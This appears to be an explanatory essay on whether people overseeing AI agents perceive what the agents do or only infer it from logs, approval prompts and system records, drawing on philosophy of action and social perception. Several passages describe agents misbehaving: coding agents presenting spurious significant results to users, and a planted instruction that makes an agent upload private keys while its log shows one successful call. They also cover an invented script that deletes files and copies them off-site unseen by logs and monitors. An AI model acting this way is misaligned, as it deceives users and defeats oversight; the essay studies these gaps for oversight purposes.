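# Can human overseers perceive an AI agent's actions, or only the traces they leave?

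## What does an AI agent do, and what reaches the person overseeing it?

An AI agent is a language model that a program, called the harness, runs in a loop. The model produces text, the harness carries out the steps the text specifies, and it returns the results to the model, which produces more text. People use agents to write software, analyse data and handle office work. Somebody usually remains responsible for checking what an agent does or for stopping it. That person is the overseer, who may be a programmer, a security analyst or the manager who wanted the work done.

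Overseers seldom watch an AI agent as it works. They mostly read logs, look over finished files and rely on the agent's closing message. These are all traces, which an action leaves behind and from which a person can learn about it. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether people perceive things themselves or only something that stands in between. They also disagree about whether one person can see what another is doing or has to infer it from movements. Both disputes apply to AI agents, because it is unclear whether an overseer who reads a trace can ever perceive what the agent did or always has to infer it. Much depends on what happens between the model's text and a change in the world, and on how much of that anyone sees.

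### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. A turn begins when the user types a request. The harness combines it with standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends everything to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something outside itself. In Bolin's example, the call names a tool ("shell"), a command that displays a file, and the folder to run it in. At this point, nothing has happened to the user's files. An overseer with a live screen can read the text as it comes in. In this case, she can read only a summary of the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts, and the rest reaches Codex only in encrypted form.

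Next the harness reads the request and, depending on its settings, may pause to ask the user for approval. Codex's standing instructions cover when to seek the user's permission for a shell command and which folders the agent may write to. An approval prompt comes before the action, so the overseer sees only a request. Someone who approves running a script by name approves everything in it, whether or not they have read it.

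If nobody objects, the harness starts a program, which sends requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to another machine. One tool call can set off many such requests. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, logged an agent that was checking a bibliography for made-up entries. The agent ran a piece of code that connected 35 times to Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, to look up seven titles. The agent's own log recorded this code as one entry. The 35 connections appear only in a system-level record, a log kept outside the agent by the operating system or network that lists programs started, files accessed and hosts contacted.

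The same event can look quite different at the two levels. In an example from *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a monitor inside the application records a successful "execute script" call, while a monitor at the system level records a process writing to a file. Neither record shows the overseer whether the process wrote to the file to fulfil the user's request or to follow an instruction that an attacker had planted in a web page. She can't simply combine the two records, either. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) points out that a command in the agent's log does not prove that the program ran, and a connection in the system's log does not identify the agent action that requested it.

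Then something in the world changes. For example, a file disappears or a message arrives in somebody's inbox. Effects can also appear after the run ends. In a test in *Agent-Warden* (2026), the agent's main task had been over for tens of seconds when a separate process tried to read a file bearing a marker of the agent's influence.

Finally, the harness appends the program's output to the text the model has already received and queries the model again. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Models*, stress that this output comes from the environment and not from the model. The distinction mattered in their work because, for part of the training, they had their model write imitation search results to save the cost of real searches. An imitation result may read like a real one, so a reader has to trust that the program that labelled the text identified its source correctly.

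The loop repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. Bolin notes that a single turn may have included hundreds of calls by then. The final message is typically a line such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for".

Some notation helps clarify what the agent's log can contain. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) treats the loop as a decision process in which the agent never has the full state of its environment. At step $t$, the environment is in state $S_t$, and the agent receives a partial observation, $O_t = \Phi(S_t)$. The model produces reasoning $Z_t$ and then an action $A_t$, which in this literature usually means a tool call. The environment moves to a new state, $S_{t+1} = \mathrm{Env}(S_t, A_t)$, and the agent receives feedback $E_t$.

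The trajectory is the harness's step-by-step log of the run. Bühler and colleagues describe it as a series of triples of thought, action and result, which are $Z_t$, $A_t$ and $E_t$ in the notation above. An overseer usually cares about the new state $S_{t+1}$, but the log captures it only to the extent that the feedback happens to reflect it. The agent also relies on this feedback, so its closing summary can agree with everything the model received and still give the overseer a false picture of the world.

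### The invoice run

A small invented case shows how this can go. An office manager tells an agent to archive last year's invoices and notify the accountant. The agent makes four tool calls:

1. It lists the invoice folder. The result gives the names of the invoices and of an archive script that somebody left there.
2. It runs the script. The result is "archive created", with a code that signals success.
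3. It checks that the archive exists. The result gives the name and size of one file.
4. It sends the accountant an email, which the mail server accepts.

The closing message reads: "I archived last year's invoices and notified the accountant."

After packing the invoices, the script also deleted the originals and copied the archive to a server outside the company. Every entry in the trajectory is accurate, but none records the deletion or the copy. The script printed nothing about either, none of the four calls opened the script to read it, and the third checked only a single file.

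Bühler and colleagues describe an attack in which one line added to an agent's written guidance leads it to run a script before reporting. The script uploads the user's private keys to an outside host, then performs the check that the user wanted. The agent's trajectory records this as one successful tool call, while the system-level record shows that the script opened the key file and connected to the host.

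What an overseer learns about the invoice run depends on where she is looking.

| View | When she gets it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | Before the script runs | The command that would start the script |
| Live screen | During the run | The four requests and their results as they arrive; the originals vanishing, if she has the folder open in a window |
| Trajectory | During the run or later | The four requests and results, with the model's stated reasoning |
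| System-level record | Usually later | The script starting, each deletion and the connection to the outside server, among many routine entries |
| Finished output | Afterwards | The archive and the email; the missing originals, if she goes to look |
| Agent's summary | Afterwards | One sentence about archiving and notifying |

With a coding agent, "live screen" mostly means a stream of text. But some agents operate a desktop as a person would, and the harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) gives the model 14 desktop-action tools to do this. Someone watching that desktop would see the windows themselves.

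Different overseers tend to get different rows of the table. The manager who asked for the work gets the last two, which can contain little information even when nothing is hidden on purpose. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four data-analysis agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result between 54 and 98 percent of the time, whereas a sound test would do so about 5 percent of the time. Someone reading one of these results sees a correct calculation but not the search that led to it.

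A security analyst may have the system-level record. A programmer may have the live stream and the approval prompts, for as long as she keeps reading them. There is often also a monitor, an automated system that reads an agent's records and flags what a person should check. According to *Misalignment monitoring*, part of OpenAI's developer documentation, the company's monitor reviews the model's reasoning and actions asynchronously, rather than in step with the run, and can stop a conversation. It checks for problems such as destructive changes and transfers of sensitive data. The invoice run includes one of each, but a monitor that received only the reasoning and the tool calls would have the same four entries as everyone else. An overseer who acts on a flag alone is relying on the monitor's judgement of a log, and OpenAI warns that a flag means only that the agent's actions need review.

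### What "directly" can mean

The claim that none of these people observed the agent directly is hard to assess, because "directly" has at least four meanings here. It can mean that the overseer perceives the action without inferring it from something else, without using an instrument, at the time it happens, or without omissions. An observation can be direct in some of these senses but not others.

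Suppose the manager has the invoice folder open in a window while the script runs, and she watches the files vanish one after another. She is using an instrument, the screen, and her view has a large gap, because the window doesn't show the copy to the outside server. Even so, she doesn't have to puzzle out that the files are being deleted. Whether she makes some quick inference from vanishing names to vanishing files is debatable, but it would be just as debatable if her view had no gaps.

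The security analyst who opens the system-level record the next morning is in nearly the opposite position. Suppose the record is complete at the system level, listing every file and connection. She still gets it late, and she has to work out that a program reading the archive and then contacting a certain address amounts to an upload, that the agent's second tool call triggered it, and that nobody had authorised it. A more complete record tends to require more inference to read. In one test attack, in which an agent read a password file and sent it to an outside server, Zheng and colleagues' program recorded 521 events, which it then merged into 37.

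Observing without an instrument is the hardest condition to meet with software. Nobody meets it in the invoice run, because everything arrives on a screen. If the agent's last step were to print a notice on the office printer instead of sending an email, the manager standing beside the printer would see the sheet directly as it came out. She would still have to infer that the agent, not a colleague, had sent it, and she could learn nothing about the originals from the sheet.

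A delay seems to affect whether an overseer can intervene more than whether she perceives what the agent did. If the manager watched a recording of her screen the next day, she would see the same pictures in the same order, but too late to stop the script. If she could have seen the deletion live without inferring it, a day's delay does not obviously mean that she has to infer it from the recording. Most people would say that they see a star, although its light left it years ago. Some philosophers draw the opposite conclusion from this example, arguing that we never see the distant object itself.

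Philosophers generally call perception direct when the perceiver does not have to infer the thing from something else she perceives. Direct perception can still be incomplete. A theatregoer behind a pillar misses half the stage, but she does not have to infer the half she sees. Such gaps can be serious for an overseer, who may perceive something the agent did and miss the part she was there to prevent.

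### Three candidate answers

One answer is that overseers do perceive agents' actions, at least sometimes. On this view, a manager watching an open folder sees an agent delete the invoices in it, much as she might see a clerk shred them. A supporter of this view could add that an overseer can read the exact text of the agent's request to run the deletion script, whereas nobody can read the step that sets a clerk's hand in motion. The obvious objection is that the request is distinct from the loss of the invoices, so reading the request doesn't amount to seeing the loss.

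A second answer is that overseers perceive the actions through a medium, as people do with a mirror, a microscope or a live camera. This mediated perception need not involve inference. A driver who sees a lorry in her mirror does not ordinarily reason from the image to the lorry, so the first two answers can both be true of the same overseer. It is hard to say which kinds of record allow mediated perception. A video feed of the agent's desktop is plainly something like a live camera. But a trajectory is a list of sentences and codes that a program has written, and it may be more like a witness's report, from which one learns of an event without perceiving it.

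The third answer is that overseers only ever infer what an agent did, because they perceive only traces of its actions. An argument that what an observer perceives is distinct from the action, and that she knows the action only through what she perceives, can be called a separation argument. Some separation arguments appeal to what actions are, and would apply to people just as well. If an action is really something inside the agent, then a manager who watches a clerk at the shredder is no better off than one who reads a log. Others appeal only to the fact that overseers learn what software did through records that some program has selected and written. If only arguments of this second kind are good, then the manager can see the clerk's shredding directly, and an overseer with better tools might come to see an agent's actions directly too.

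## Is an action an inner event whose effects are all that anyone sees?

One of the separation arguments is about human action rather than software. According to this argument, when a person raises her arm, nobody watching sees her action. They see only its effect, her arm going up.

Jennifer Hornsby supplied the main steps in her book *Actions* (1980). She and E. J. Lowe then argued over whether actions are visible in five short articles in the journal *Analysis*, beginning with Lowe's *All Actions Occur inside the Body* (1981). The argument runs like this:

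1. Someone who raises her arm causes her arm to rise.
2. So her raising of her arm is an event that causes another event, the rising of her arm.
3. Causes come before their effects.
4. The events that come before the rising and cause it happen inside her body.
5. So her raising of her arm happens inside her body.
6. Onlookers can't see what happens inside her body.
7. So onlookers see only what her action produces.

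Hornsby's book argues that actions are inside the body. Her critics complained that this would hide actions from view, though in 1980 she was still inclined to think that people see one another's actions.

### Raising and rising

The first two steps depend on verbs like "move", which can be transitive or intransitive. The verb is transitive in "Alf moved the plate", where it takes an object, and intransitive in "the plate moved". "Boil" and "shake" work the same way, so if Susan boiled some water, the water boiled. "The movement of Alf's arm" can therefore mean Alf's moving of his arm or the arm's motion. *Do Actions Occur Inside the Body?* (Steward, 2001) explains Hornsby's view that only the transitive movement could be an action. If somebody asks what Alf did, we can answer that he raised his arm, but not that his arm went up.

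Step 1 seems to say little more than what "raise" means. Hornsby traced the general claim behind it to a work of 1668 and knew of nobody who had questioned it. Step 2 goes further. Hornsby's example was Rupert waking Rachel, which she analysed as a statement about two events:

$$\exists e\,\exists f\,\big(\mathrm{Action}(\text{Rupert}, e) \wedge \mathrm{Cause}(e, f) \wedge \mathrm{WakeUp}(\text{Rachel}, f)\big)$$

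The formula means that some action of Rupert's, event $e$, causes Rachel's waking up, event $f$. The cause is Rupert in the ordinary sentence but an event in the formula, and most of the replies are objections to this change.

Hornsby had a second argument for the same conclusion. Whenever someone clenches her fist, muscles in her forearm contract slightly before the fist closes. Suppose she wants to contract those muscles for an experimenter, and does so by clenching her fist. If this means that her action caused the contraction, then the action came before the contraction and must have been an event further inside her body, because only such events come before the contraction and cause it.

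### Trying and failing

Hornsby's third argument uses the claim that every action is a trying. She held that someone who raises her arm without difficulty still tries to raise it, though people don't usually say so, and that her trying and her action are one event. Someone can also try and achieve nothing. William James described one of a Dr Landry's patients, who had lost all feeling in one arm but could still move it. With his eyes closed, the patient tried to put the arm on top of his head while somebody held it down. When he opened his eyes, he was surprised to find that it hadn't moved.

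If the patient's trying never reached the surface of his body, it seems to have happened inside him. A successful trying presumably starts the same way, and the arm's rising is then a further event that follows if nothing prevents it. So if actions are tryings, they happen inside the body too.

Some philosophers hold that trying to do something is always doing some simpler physical thing with that aim. Ruben, in *The Physical Action Theory of Trying*, gives the example of a man who tries to stop a flood by lowering a barrier, and tries to lower the barrier by turning a handle. If the barrier sticks, he has still turned the handle, and his trying to lower the barrier could be that turning. If the handle sticks as well, his trying would have to be a movement of his hand, but a completely paralysed limb makes no movement. Ruben thinks that a patient with such a limb still tried, since a person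 who had merely intended to move it would have no reason to be surprised when it stayed still. He also points out that the man could lower the barrier with one hand while closing a sluice with the other, and his one attempt to stop the flood can't be identical to two different actions.

Ruben's cases make it hard to deny that some tryings involve no bodily movement, but they don't show where a trying is. Steward accepts that all actions are tryings but sees no reason to locate them inside the body. She compares trying to deciding, which happens wherever the person is and has no more exact location. She adds that an onlooker can see somebody do something even when nothing visibly changes. A passer-by who mistakes a man pretending to be dead for a corpse and runs for help has still seen him pretending.

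### Would an inner action be invisible?

Even if actions are inside the body, step 6 needs support, because people might still see an action by seeing the place where it happens, the person whose action it is, or its effects, as Hornsby suggested in 1980. Hyman rejects all three suggestions in *Three Fallacies about Action*. Someone who can see Hyde Park while a man is walking there does not necessarily see him walking. Nor does anyone see a door open inside a house by looking at the house from the street, or see an engine's pistons move by watching the car accelerate.

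Hyman's examples are convincing for nerves and pistons, and they matter for overseers because it is tempting to say of someone reading a log that "she saw it in its effects". But they also make the whole argument look suspicious, because people often say that they saw someone wave, and they don't mean that they saw the result of a wave. Steward argues that since "she saw the ball rolling down the hill" seems to imply that she saw a rolling of the ball, "she saw Jones raise his arm" should imply that she saw a raising of his arm by Jones. Steward admits that this is not conclusive, since a strong enough case for inner actions could justify giving up the inference. But it puts the burden of proof on the case for inner actions, and step 2 is much less secure than the everyday observation that people see each other wave.

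### Causing without a cause

Steward accepts that a person who raises her arm causes it to rise, and that the person's action is her causing of the rising. But Steward denies that the action is therefore a *cause* of the rising, so she rejects the move from step 1 to step 2. Her best example is a washing machine. Switches click and circuits close inside it, and these are among the causes of the clothes' spinning. The machine's spinning of the clothes is not another of these causes. The whole machine does it, and anyone in the room can watch it, even though they can't see the switches. Similarly, nerve signals are among the causes of an arm's rising, but the person does the raising, and it happens where she is.

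This reply keeps actions visible without denying any physiology, but it has odd consequences. When a woman contracts her muscles by clenching her fist, Steward has to say that her contracting of them ends only when the fist has closed, after the contraction itself has taken place. Steward compares this to a golfer's swing, which continues after the club has hit the ball. Her reply also requires events that nobody could identify by studying nerves and muscles alone, because a causing must belong to someone or something. She thinks this is correct, since someone who looks inside a body finds neurons firing and food digesting but no longer sees the person.

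Hyman takes the same distinction further and says that an action is a relation between an agent and a change, not an event in the sequence. He had developed this view with Maria Alvarez in *Agents and their Actions* (1998). If a queen poisons a king, a chain of events runs from her nerves through the phial to his death, but on this view her killing of him is not one of those events. Hyman argues that treating actions as events leads to a regress. If Mary's rocking of a cradle is an event that causes the cradle to rock, then an explosion's rocking of a building should also be an event, separate from the explosion, that causes the building to rock. That event would rock the building too, so its rocking of the building would be a further event, and so on without end. Zárdai, in *Agents in Movement*, objects that this kind of view leaves it unclear how moving one's own arm differs from moving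 a shelf, since it treats both as an agent standing in a causal relation to a motion.

In *Reply to Alec Hinshelwood*, Steward defends the claim that a bodily movement is a causal result of the action, which is close to what she had resisted in 2001. She still holds that onlookers see both. A statue and the lump of clay it is made from are in the same place, but they are different things, because squashing the clay destroys the statue and not the lump. Likewise, a person's raising her arm and the arm's rising can share a place and still differ, because she can raise her arm eagerly but the arm can't rise eagerly. So the argument that actions are hidden needs the claim that an action is somewhere other than the movement, as well as the claim that the two are distinct.

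### One event that is both

Others deny that there are two events. In the best-known version of this view, an action is just a bodily movement with the right mental causes. Smith (2021) defends this version in *Are actions bodily movements?* but acknowledges that it has fewer supporters than it once had. It implies that onlookers can see actions, because they can see bodily movements. But it also implies that the movement is the same sort of thing whether a person raises her arm or the wind lifts it, so an onlooker would still not see what makes it an action.

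Adrian Haddock (2005) identifies the action with the movement but does not accept that last part. He thinks Hornsby's account cuts people off from their own bodies, as if they worked their arms from behind a set of controls. He models his alternative on a theory of perception called disjunctivism. When it looks to Jane as if there is a cup in front of her, either she is seeing a cup or it merely looks that way. According to disjunctivists, these are two different kinds of state, and seeing the cup does not consist of a basic experience common to both plus a real cup. Haddock treats movement in the same way. When Jane's arm goes up, either she is raising it or it is merely rising. If she is raising it, there is no mere rising for her action to cause, so step 2 is false.

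A drawback of this view is that two movements can match in every visible detail and still be fundamentally different events. An onlooker who sees Jane raise her arm sees an action, but she could easily have mistaken an arm lifted by a gust of wind for one. That may be acceptable, since people who see real cups could also be fooled by good fakes. A harder problem is that causing something seems distinct from the thing caused, just as Caesar's murder seems distinct from his death. Hyman makes this objection to anyone who identifies raising with rising, and Steward's point about eagerness also counts against Haddock. Haddock could answer that one event can be eager as a raising and not as a rising, but he would then have to explain how "cause" fits into the meaning of "raise".

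Hornsby tried to provide one after giving up her old view. In *Actions*, she had treated a person's raising her arm and the arm's rising as separate events. Hornsby (2012), in *Actions and Activity*, acknowledges that this "apparently renders actions invisible", and now attributes the problem to the assumption that causation always links one particular event to another. On her new account, a woman raising her arm is engaged in an activity, and throughout that activity she is causing her arm to go up. There aren't two events, one before the other, and she can therefore reject both steps 2 and 3.

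Hornsby compares activity in this sense to stuff, such as beer, rather than to a long event. "There is beer in the fridge" doesn't mention any particular thing, even if the beer is in six bottles. "Sebastian was strolling at 2 a.m." doesn't mention a particular stroll either, and it is true no matter when he set out or went home. Strolls are made of strolling, as puddles of beer are made of beer. Zárdai reports a simpler example from Rowland Stout that supports the same view. The sea's washing away of a sandcastle causes the castle to collapse, but it doesn't happen before the collapse, which is part of the washing away.

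Hornsby's later account requires the most new metaphysics of the three, because it adds something to the world that cannot be counted and makes causation part of it. But it easily handles interrupted actions. A woman stopped halfway was raising her arm, although she never raised it as far as she meant to. In her reply to Hinshelwood, Steward admits that she is also drawn to the idea that a person can cause her arm to move without causing an event of its moving. So Hornsby and Steward, two of the people who did most to develop the idea of a separate action, now doubt the step that distinguishes the action from the movement.

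### A deletion that the operating system refuses

None of these philosophers was writing about AI agents, but some of their claims apply to AI agents too. Steward accepts that the washing machine in her example spins the clothes, even though it has no intentions. Hyman argues that wasps, trees and soap all act, because to act is to cause a change. The question of whether anyone can see an intention in an agent's behaviour can therefore be left for later.

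Suppose the manager in the invoice case later asks her agent to delete a folder of old contracts. The model emits a tool call with a delete command, but when the harness runs it, the operating system blocks the command because the agent's account lacks permission to delete those files. The model receives the error "permission denied", and the contracts are still there.

It is natural to say that the agent tried to delete the contracts and failed, but this leaves open what it did. Candlish and Wilson (1988), in *Moving*, ask where actions start and stop, and for an agent's run there are at least three possible answers. The table compares the refused deletion with one that goes through.

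| Candidate for the action | If the deletion succeeds | If the system refuses | What an overseer could perceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's computation | It happens | It happens, and can be exactly the same | Nothing in ordinary use |
| The emitted tool call | It happens | It happens, word for word the same | The full text, live or in the log |
| The executed change | The files disappear | Nothing changes | The files vanishing, if she has the folder open, or an untouched folder |

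The computation is the closest match for Hornsby's inner trying. The model has no information about the refusal until after it has made the call, so everything it computes up to that point can be the same whether or not the call is refused. If the action is the computation, the agent did exactly the same thing in both cases, and "deleted the contracts" adds only that the call succeeded. But Steward's worry about looking inside a body applies here too. The computation is arithmetic, often on a machine that is serving other customers at the same moment, and nothing in a single multiplication is about contracts. Engineers can record these numbers, so they aren't hidden in the way that a nerve signal is hidden from a passer-by, but that leaves open whether reading them would show anyone the action.

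The tool call is a better candidate for the trying. As in Ruben's flood example, the agent fails at one thing, deleting the files, but succeeds at something simpler, running the command. The counterpart to the paralysed patient would be an agent whose server crashed after the model had begun computing but before it produced a word. It is hard to see what would justify saying that this agent had tried. Ruben's evidence that the patient tried is his surprise, but after such a crash the log would contain no call and the restarted model would have nothing to be mistaken about. So the attempts that an overseer would have reason to believe in are mostly ones she can read.

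However, the call can't be the deletion, because in the refused case there was a call but no deletion. Counting the delete commands in a trajectory would wrongly include that case. The call is more like an order than a movement of the arm, but people can also do things by giving orders. Hyman notes that Louis XIV built Versailles, though not with his own hands. In the same sense, the agent deletes files when the operating system removes them at its request, but not when the system refuses.

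That leaves the change itself, which the manager cares about most and may well perceive if she has the folder open. By Hyman's reasoning, though, the action is the causing of the files' disappearance, not the disappearance itself. The files would disappear in the same way if a colleague or a scheduled clean-up deleted them. In the refused case there is no change, so a manager who checked the folder would conclude that nothing had happened, even though the agent had just tried to remove documents that its account had no right to touch. If she oversees the agent for safety, she may need to know about that attempt as much as about a successful deletion.

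### Where the body stops being a guide

However we draw an AI agent's boundary, the manager can read the tool call, which is the part of the action that corresponds to the trying. The original argument's inference from "inside the agent" to "out of sight" is plausible for bodies, since people can't see through skin, but it fails for AI agents. If the agent is the model and the harness together, the tool call passes between two of its parts, much as a signal passes from brain to muscle. Yet the manager can read it in full, and the harness may even show it to her for approval before anything happens. If the agent is only the model, the call is at its surface, not inside it.

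An overseer reading a trajectory can see the agent's request but has to infer whether it had any effect. If Hornsby's early view is right, someone watching a person raise her arm has the opposite difficulty, because she sees the arm go up and has to infer the act behind it.

The agent can't perceive its effects any more directly than its overseers can. Landry's patient is a strange case because a healthy person feels her arm move, but his situation is normal for an AI agent, which learns of its effects only through the text that the harness returns.

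The timing also differs. A person guides her arm all the way up, so Hornsby can say that she is raising it for as long as it rises. When an agent starts a long deletion, the model usually computes nothing until the result comes back. If the power fails after 400 of 1,000 files have been deleted, it is fair to say that the agent was deleting the folder and didn't finish, but only if "the agent" includes the harness and the program it started, because the model had finished its part before the first file was deleted. On Hornsby's account, this differs from the refused deletion because only the interrupted one includes any deleting, but a log that records only "command failed" doesn't show the difference.

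Steward's reply loses the most force when applied to software instead of bodies. She locates an action wherever the agent is, and the statue comparison works because an onlooker can see both the raising and the rising by looking in one place. But the model may be running in a data centre, the harness on the manager's laptop and the files stored on a company server, so no single place contains them all. Although someone who looks at Landry's patient is at least looking at the agent, looking at an unchanged folder isn't looking at the agent that is trying to empty it.

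The nearest equivalent to watching the washing machine would be to have two windows open side by side, with the delete command appearing in one and the contracts vanishing from the other a moment later. If the manager also knows how the agent works, she might say that she watched it delete them. An opponent would say that she saw a command and a disappearance and quickly inferred that one caused the other. The argument from the body cannot settle this disagreement, because it was about an event that nobody could see. Here both events are on her screen, though she may be unable to see that one caused the other.

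## Can an intention be seen in behaviour, or must it be inferred?

Suppose the manager with the two windows open can see that the delete command made the contracts vanish. A second separation argument implies that she still hasn't seen an action. A leg may swing up because its owner means to kick or because a doctor has tapped the knee, and only the intended movement is an action. Nobody can see another person's intentions, so an onlooker sees the leg move and has to infer that its owner kicked. This argument would apply even if every action took place on the surface of the body.

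Pacherie (2005), in *Perceiving intentions*, traces this reasoning to a view of the mind that goes back to Descartes. On this view, a deliberate movement differs from a reflex only in its mental causes, which onlookers can't observe. Psychologists often take it for granted that these causes are unobservable. Krueger and Overgaard, in *Seeing Subjectivity*, quote a handbook chapter in which Epley and Waytz say that people leap from behaviour to unobservable mental states so routinely that they seem unaware of doing it.

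The claim that mental states are unobservable seems to mean more than that they are hidden in the skull. In *Why Direct Social Perception Theory Needs To Be More Gibsonian*, Meyer and Baggs (2025) retell a thought experiment by Varga about a machine that displays an angry person's brain activity as it happens. Varga expects us to say that we would see the angry person's brain but not the anger. If no possible view would count as seeing anger, the claim starts to look like a decision about how to use the word "see".

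### Is a frown part of being angry?

Shaun Gallagher, a prominent defender of direct social perception, says that when he looks at his car, he sees a car, rather than perceiving redness and a shape and then inferring a car from them. He thinks that in most everyday encounters people see what others feel and intend just as directly, without a separate step of theorising.

Krueger and Overgaard broadly agree but think that defenders are vague about how behaviour "expresses" a mental state. If a frown is merely an effect of anger, an onlooker still has to infer the anger from it. Joel Smith suggests a closer connection. We experience a tomato as a solid thing with a back, though we see only its front, and someone's anger might be present in her frown in a similar way. Krueger and Overgaard reply, following Husserl, that an onlooker can walk round a tomato to see its back but cannot bring anger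 into view by moving. They prefer the bolder claim that the frown is part of the anger. They argue that some mental states consist partly of what happens in the nervous system and partly of what the body does.

Their evidence includes people with Moebius syndrome, who are born with paralysed faces. One said he thinks happy or thinks sad but may not actually feel it. Another reported stronger feelings after she learned to copy gestures she saw on holiday in Spain. Botox injections, which stop some facial muscles from moving, also seem to weaken emotional experience. These findings suggest that expression affects feeling, but that doesn't make it part of the feeling, just as coffee makes people more alert without being part of their alertness.

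Krueger and Overgaard also argue that people perceive emotions. If you learn that the angry woman in a photograph is an actress following instructions, you stop believing that she is angry, but she still looks angry. We usually drop an inference when we learn that its conclusion is false, whereas visual illusions persist. This is a good reason to think that people see an angry look. But the actress isn't angry, so seeing the look can't be enough to see anger, and Krueger and Overgaard accept that the example fits Smith's view equally well.

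Observers also cannot always tell from a face alone which emotion a person feels. Butterfill (2015), in *Perceiving Expressions of Emotion*, cites evidence that the same face can express great joy with one body posture and great anguish with another. Some defenders of direct social perception therefore treat an emotion as a Gestalt, a whole that is more than the sum of its parts. A melody stays the same in a new key even if every note changes, and joy might similarly be a pattern across face, posture, voice and situation. This is one of three strategies that Meyer and Baggs find in recent defences. The others are to collect experimental evidence and to adopt Elizabeth Anscombe's account of intention.

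Pierre Jacob poses a dilemma for all such views. If the frown doesn't constitute the anger, someone who sees the frown sees only behaviour. If it does, anger is nothing more than frowning and the like, which is behaviourism, and behaviourism leaves out what it is like to be angry. Krueger and Overgaard answer that "constitutes" can mean "is the whole of" or "is part of". People see an iceberg by seeing its tip, which is part of the iceberg and not a separate object. A frown could likewise be the visible part of an anger that is mostly out of sight.

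This avoids the dilemma as Jacob stated it. But the visible and hidden parts of an iceberg are both ice, whereas a frown seems quite unlike a feeling. Krueger and Overgaard reply that this objection assumes the division between inner and outer that they reject. That is fair, but it means the iceberg analogy won't persuade anyone who accepts the division.

### Which intentions could anyone see?

In *On Whether We Can See Intentions*, Spaulding tests the direct perception view on intentions, which should be a favourable case for it because an intention to do something is closely tied to doing it. Spaulding distinguishes three kinds of intention. A woman may decide on Monday to phone her father on his birthday, but her behaviour need not show this *future-directed* intention. When the day comes, she has a *present* intention to call him now, on this phone. As she reaches for it, a *motor* intention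 guides her hand without deliberation.

Spaulding accepts that onlookers see at least the outward part of motor intentions. When a woman reaches for her phone, they see her hand's movement as a grasp without having to work it out. But even a modern follower of Descartes could accept this, and defenders of direct perception claim more. The reach doesn't show whether the woman is about to ring her father or a taxi. Someone who knows it is her father's birthday could make a good guess, but Spaulding counts that as inference. She concludes that direct perception of intentions is either banal or highly implausible.

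Dan Zahavi replies that seeing a coffee cup also depends on context and background knowledge, yet we don't infer the cup. He is right that a need for context doesn't rule out perception, but this doesn't show that context can make every intention visible. The woman's reach may look exactly the same whichever number she means to dial.

Spaulding also argues that perception is automatic, whereas people can choose whether to wonder what someone rummaging in her purse is looking for, and can reason about it consciously. This argument seems less decisive, because people can also reason about what a shape in the fog is, and that doesn't show that they infer that there is a cup on the desk in front of them.

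Anscombe's account is more radical because it denies that an intention is something extra behind the movement. Meyer and Baggs, drawing on Segundo-Ortin and Kalis, explain that for Anscombe an action is intentional if a "Why?" that asks for the agent's reason applies to it. The answers place the action in a series of means and ends, as when someone fills a kettle to make tea. If her intention is this order of means and ends in her actions, a person who watches her fill the kettle, switch it on and fetch the teapot is watching the intention itself unfold.

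This works better for long stretches of behaviour than for single movements, because when the woman's hand reaches the phone, the series has hardly begun. Anscombe also held that actions are intentional only under some descriptions. In Meyer and Baggs's example, a person eating a cookie may be both satisfying her hunger and stealing a colleague's dessert. She may not know that the cookie was her colleague's, and an onlooker can't tell just from seeing her eat it whether she meant to steal.

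### What a movement gives away

Pacherie disputes the premise that deliberate and involuntary movements look alike. An arm reaching out to grasp something moves differently from an arm reaching out to hit it, and people choose their grip on an object to suit what they will do with it next. Pacherie describes experiments in which Runeson and Frykholm (1983) filmed actors in the dark with lights attached to their joints, so that viewers saw only moving dots. When the actors lifted boxes, viewers could tell how heavy an actor expected a box to be and whether she was right. They could also tell when an actor was pretending that a load was heavier than it was. Studies of handwriting suggest that viewers can predict from the way a hand writes the letter "l" whether an "l", an "i" or an "n" will follow.

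Footballers who fake a foul give themselves away too. Meyer and Baggs describe a study in which Morris and Lewis (2010) showed people videos of players falling after real and simulated collisions. The viewers largely agreed about who was pretending, and their answers mostly matched the instructions the players had been given. One possible clue is that a player hit in the chest clutches his face, but viewers could also use that clue to infer that he is pretending.

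These experiments make it hard to deny that intentions leave traces in movement. They don't show that viewers perceive the intentions, because viewers might instead infer them quickly from the same cues. The dots and the handwriting also mostly reveal the next moment of a movement, which is close to the motor intentions that Spaulding conceded.

Results for slightly longer-range intentions conflict. *Kinematic priming of action predictions* (Scaliti, Pullar and colleagues, 2023) found that the way a person moves gives viewers rapid, implicit access to information about her intention. But *Adults do not distinguish action intentions based on movement kinematics* (Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius) used more naturalistic scenes, in which someone grasped an object either to drink from it or to put it somewhere, and found that adults did not distinguish the two intentions from the movement.

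In ordinary life, observers have more information than the movement alone provides. Chambon, Domenech and colleagues (2011), in *What Are They Up To?*, distinguish the information in a movement from the observer's prior expectations. A brain-imaging study that Spaulding describes shows why this distinction matters. Participants watched clips of tea things alone, of a hand grasping a cup against an empty background, and of the same grasp among the tea things. The researchers were studying mirror neurons, which are active both when someone acts and when she watches another person do the same thing. The relevant brain areas responded most strongly to the grasp among the tea things, and the researchers concluded that mirror neurons encode intentions. But the hand moved in the same way with or without the tea things, so the extra response must have come from the setting.

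### Goals without intentions

Smortchkova argues in *Seeing goal-directedness* that people can see that a movement is directed at a goal, but can't see an intention, because it is a private mental state. A goal here is only the outcome in which a visible movement ends, whether or not any mental state guides the movement. On this view, someone watching a hand go round a jug to reach a cup sees the movement as an efficient way of getting to the cup.

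Smortchkova relies partly on an experiment by Gao, Scholl and McCarthy (2012), who scanned the brains of people watching coloured discs. One disc, the "wolf", chased another, the "sheep", and a third was a bystander. A region on the side of the brain that also responds to faces and moving bodies was most active when the wolf switched targets, and it did not respond this way to random motion. Discs have no limbs, so the region can't simply be detecting how bodies move.

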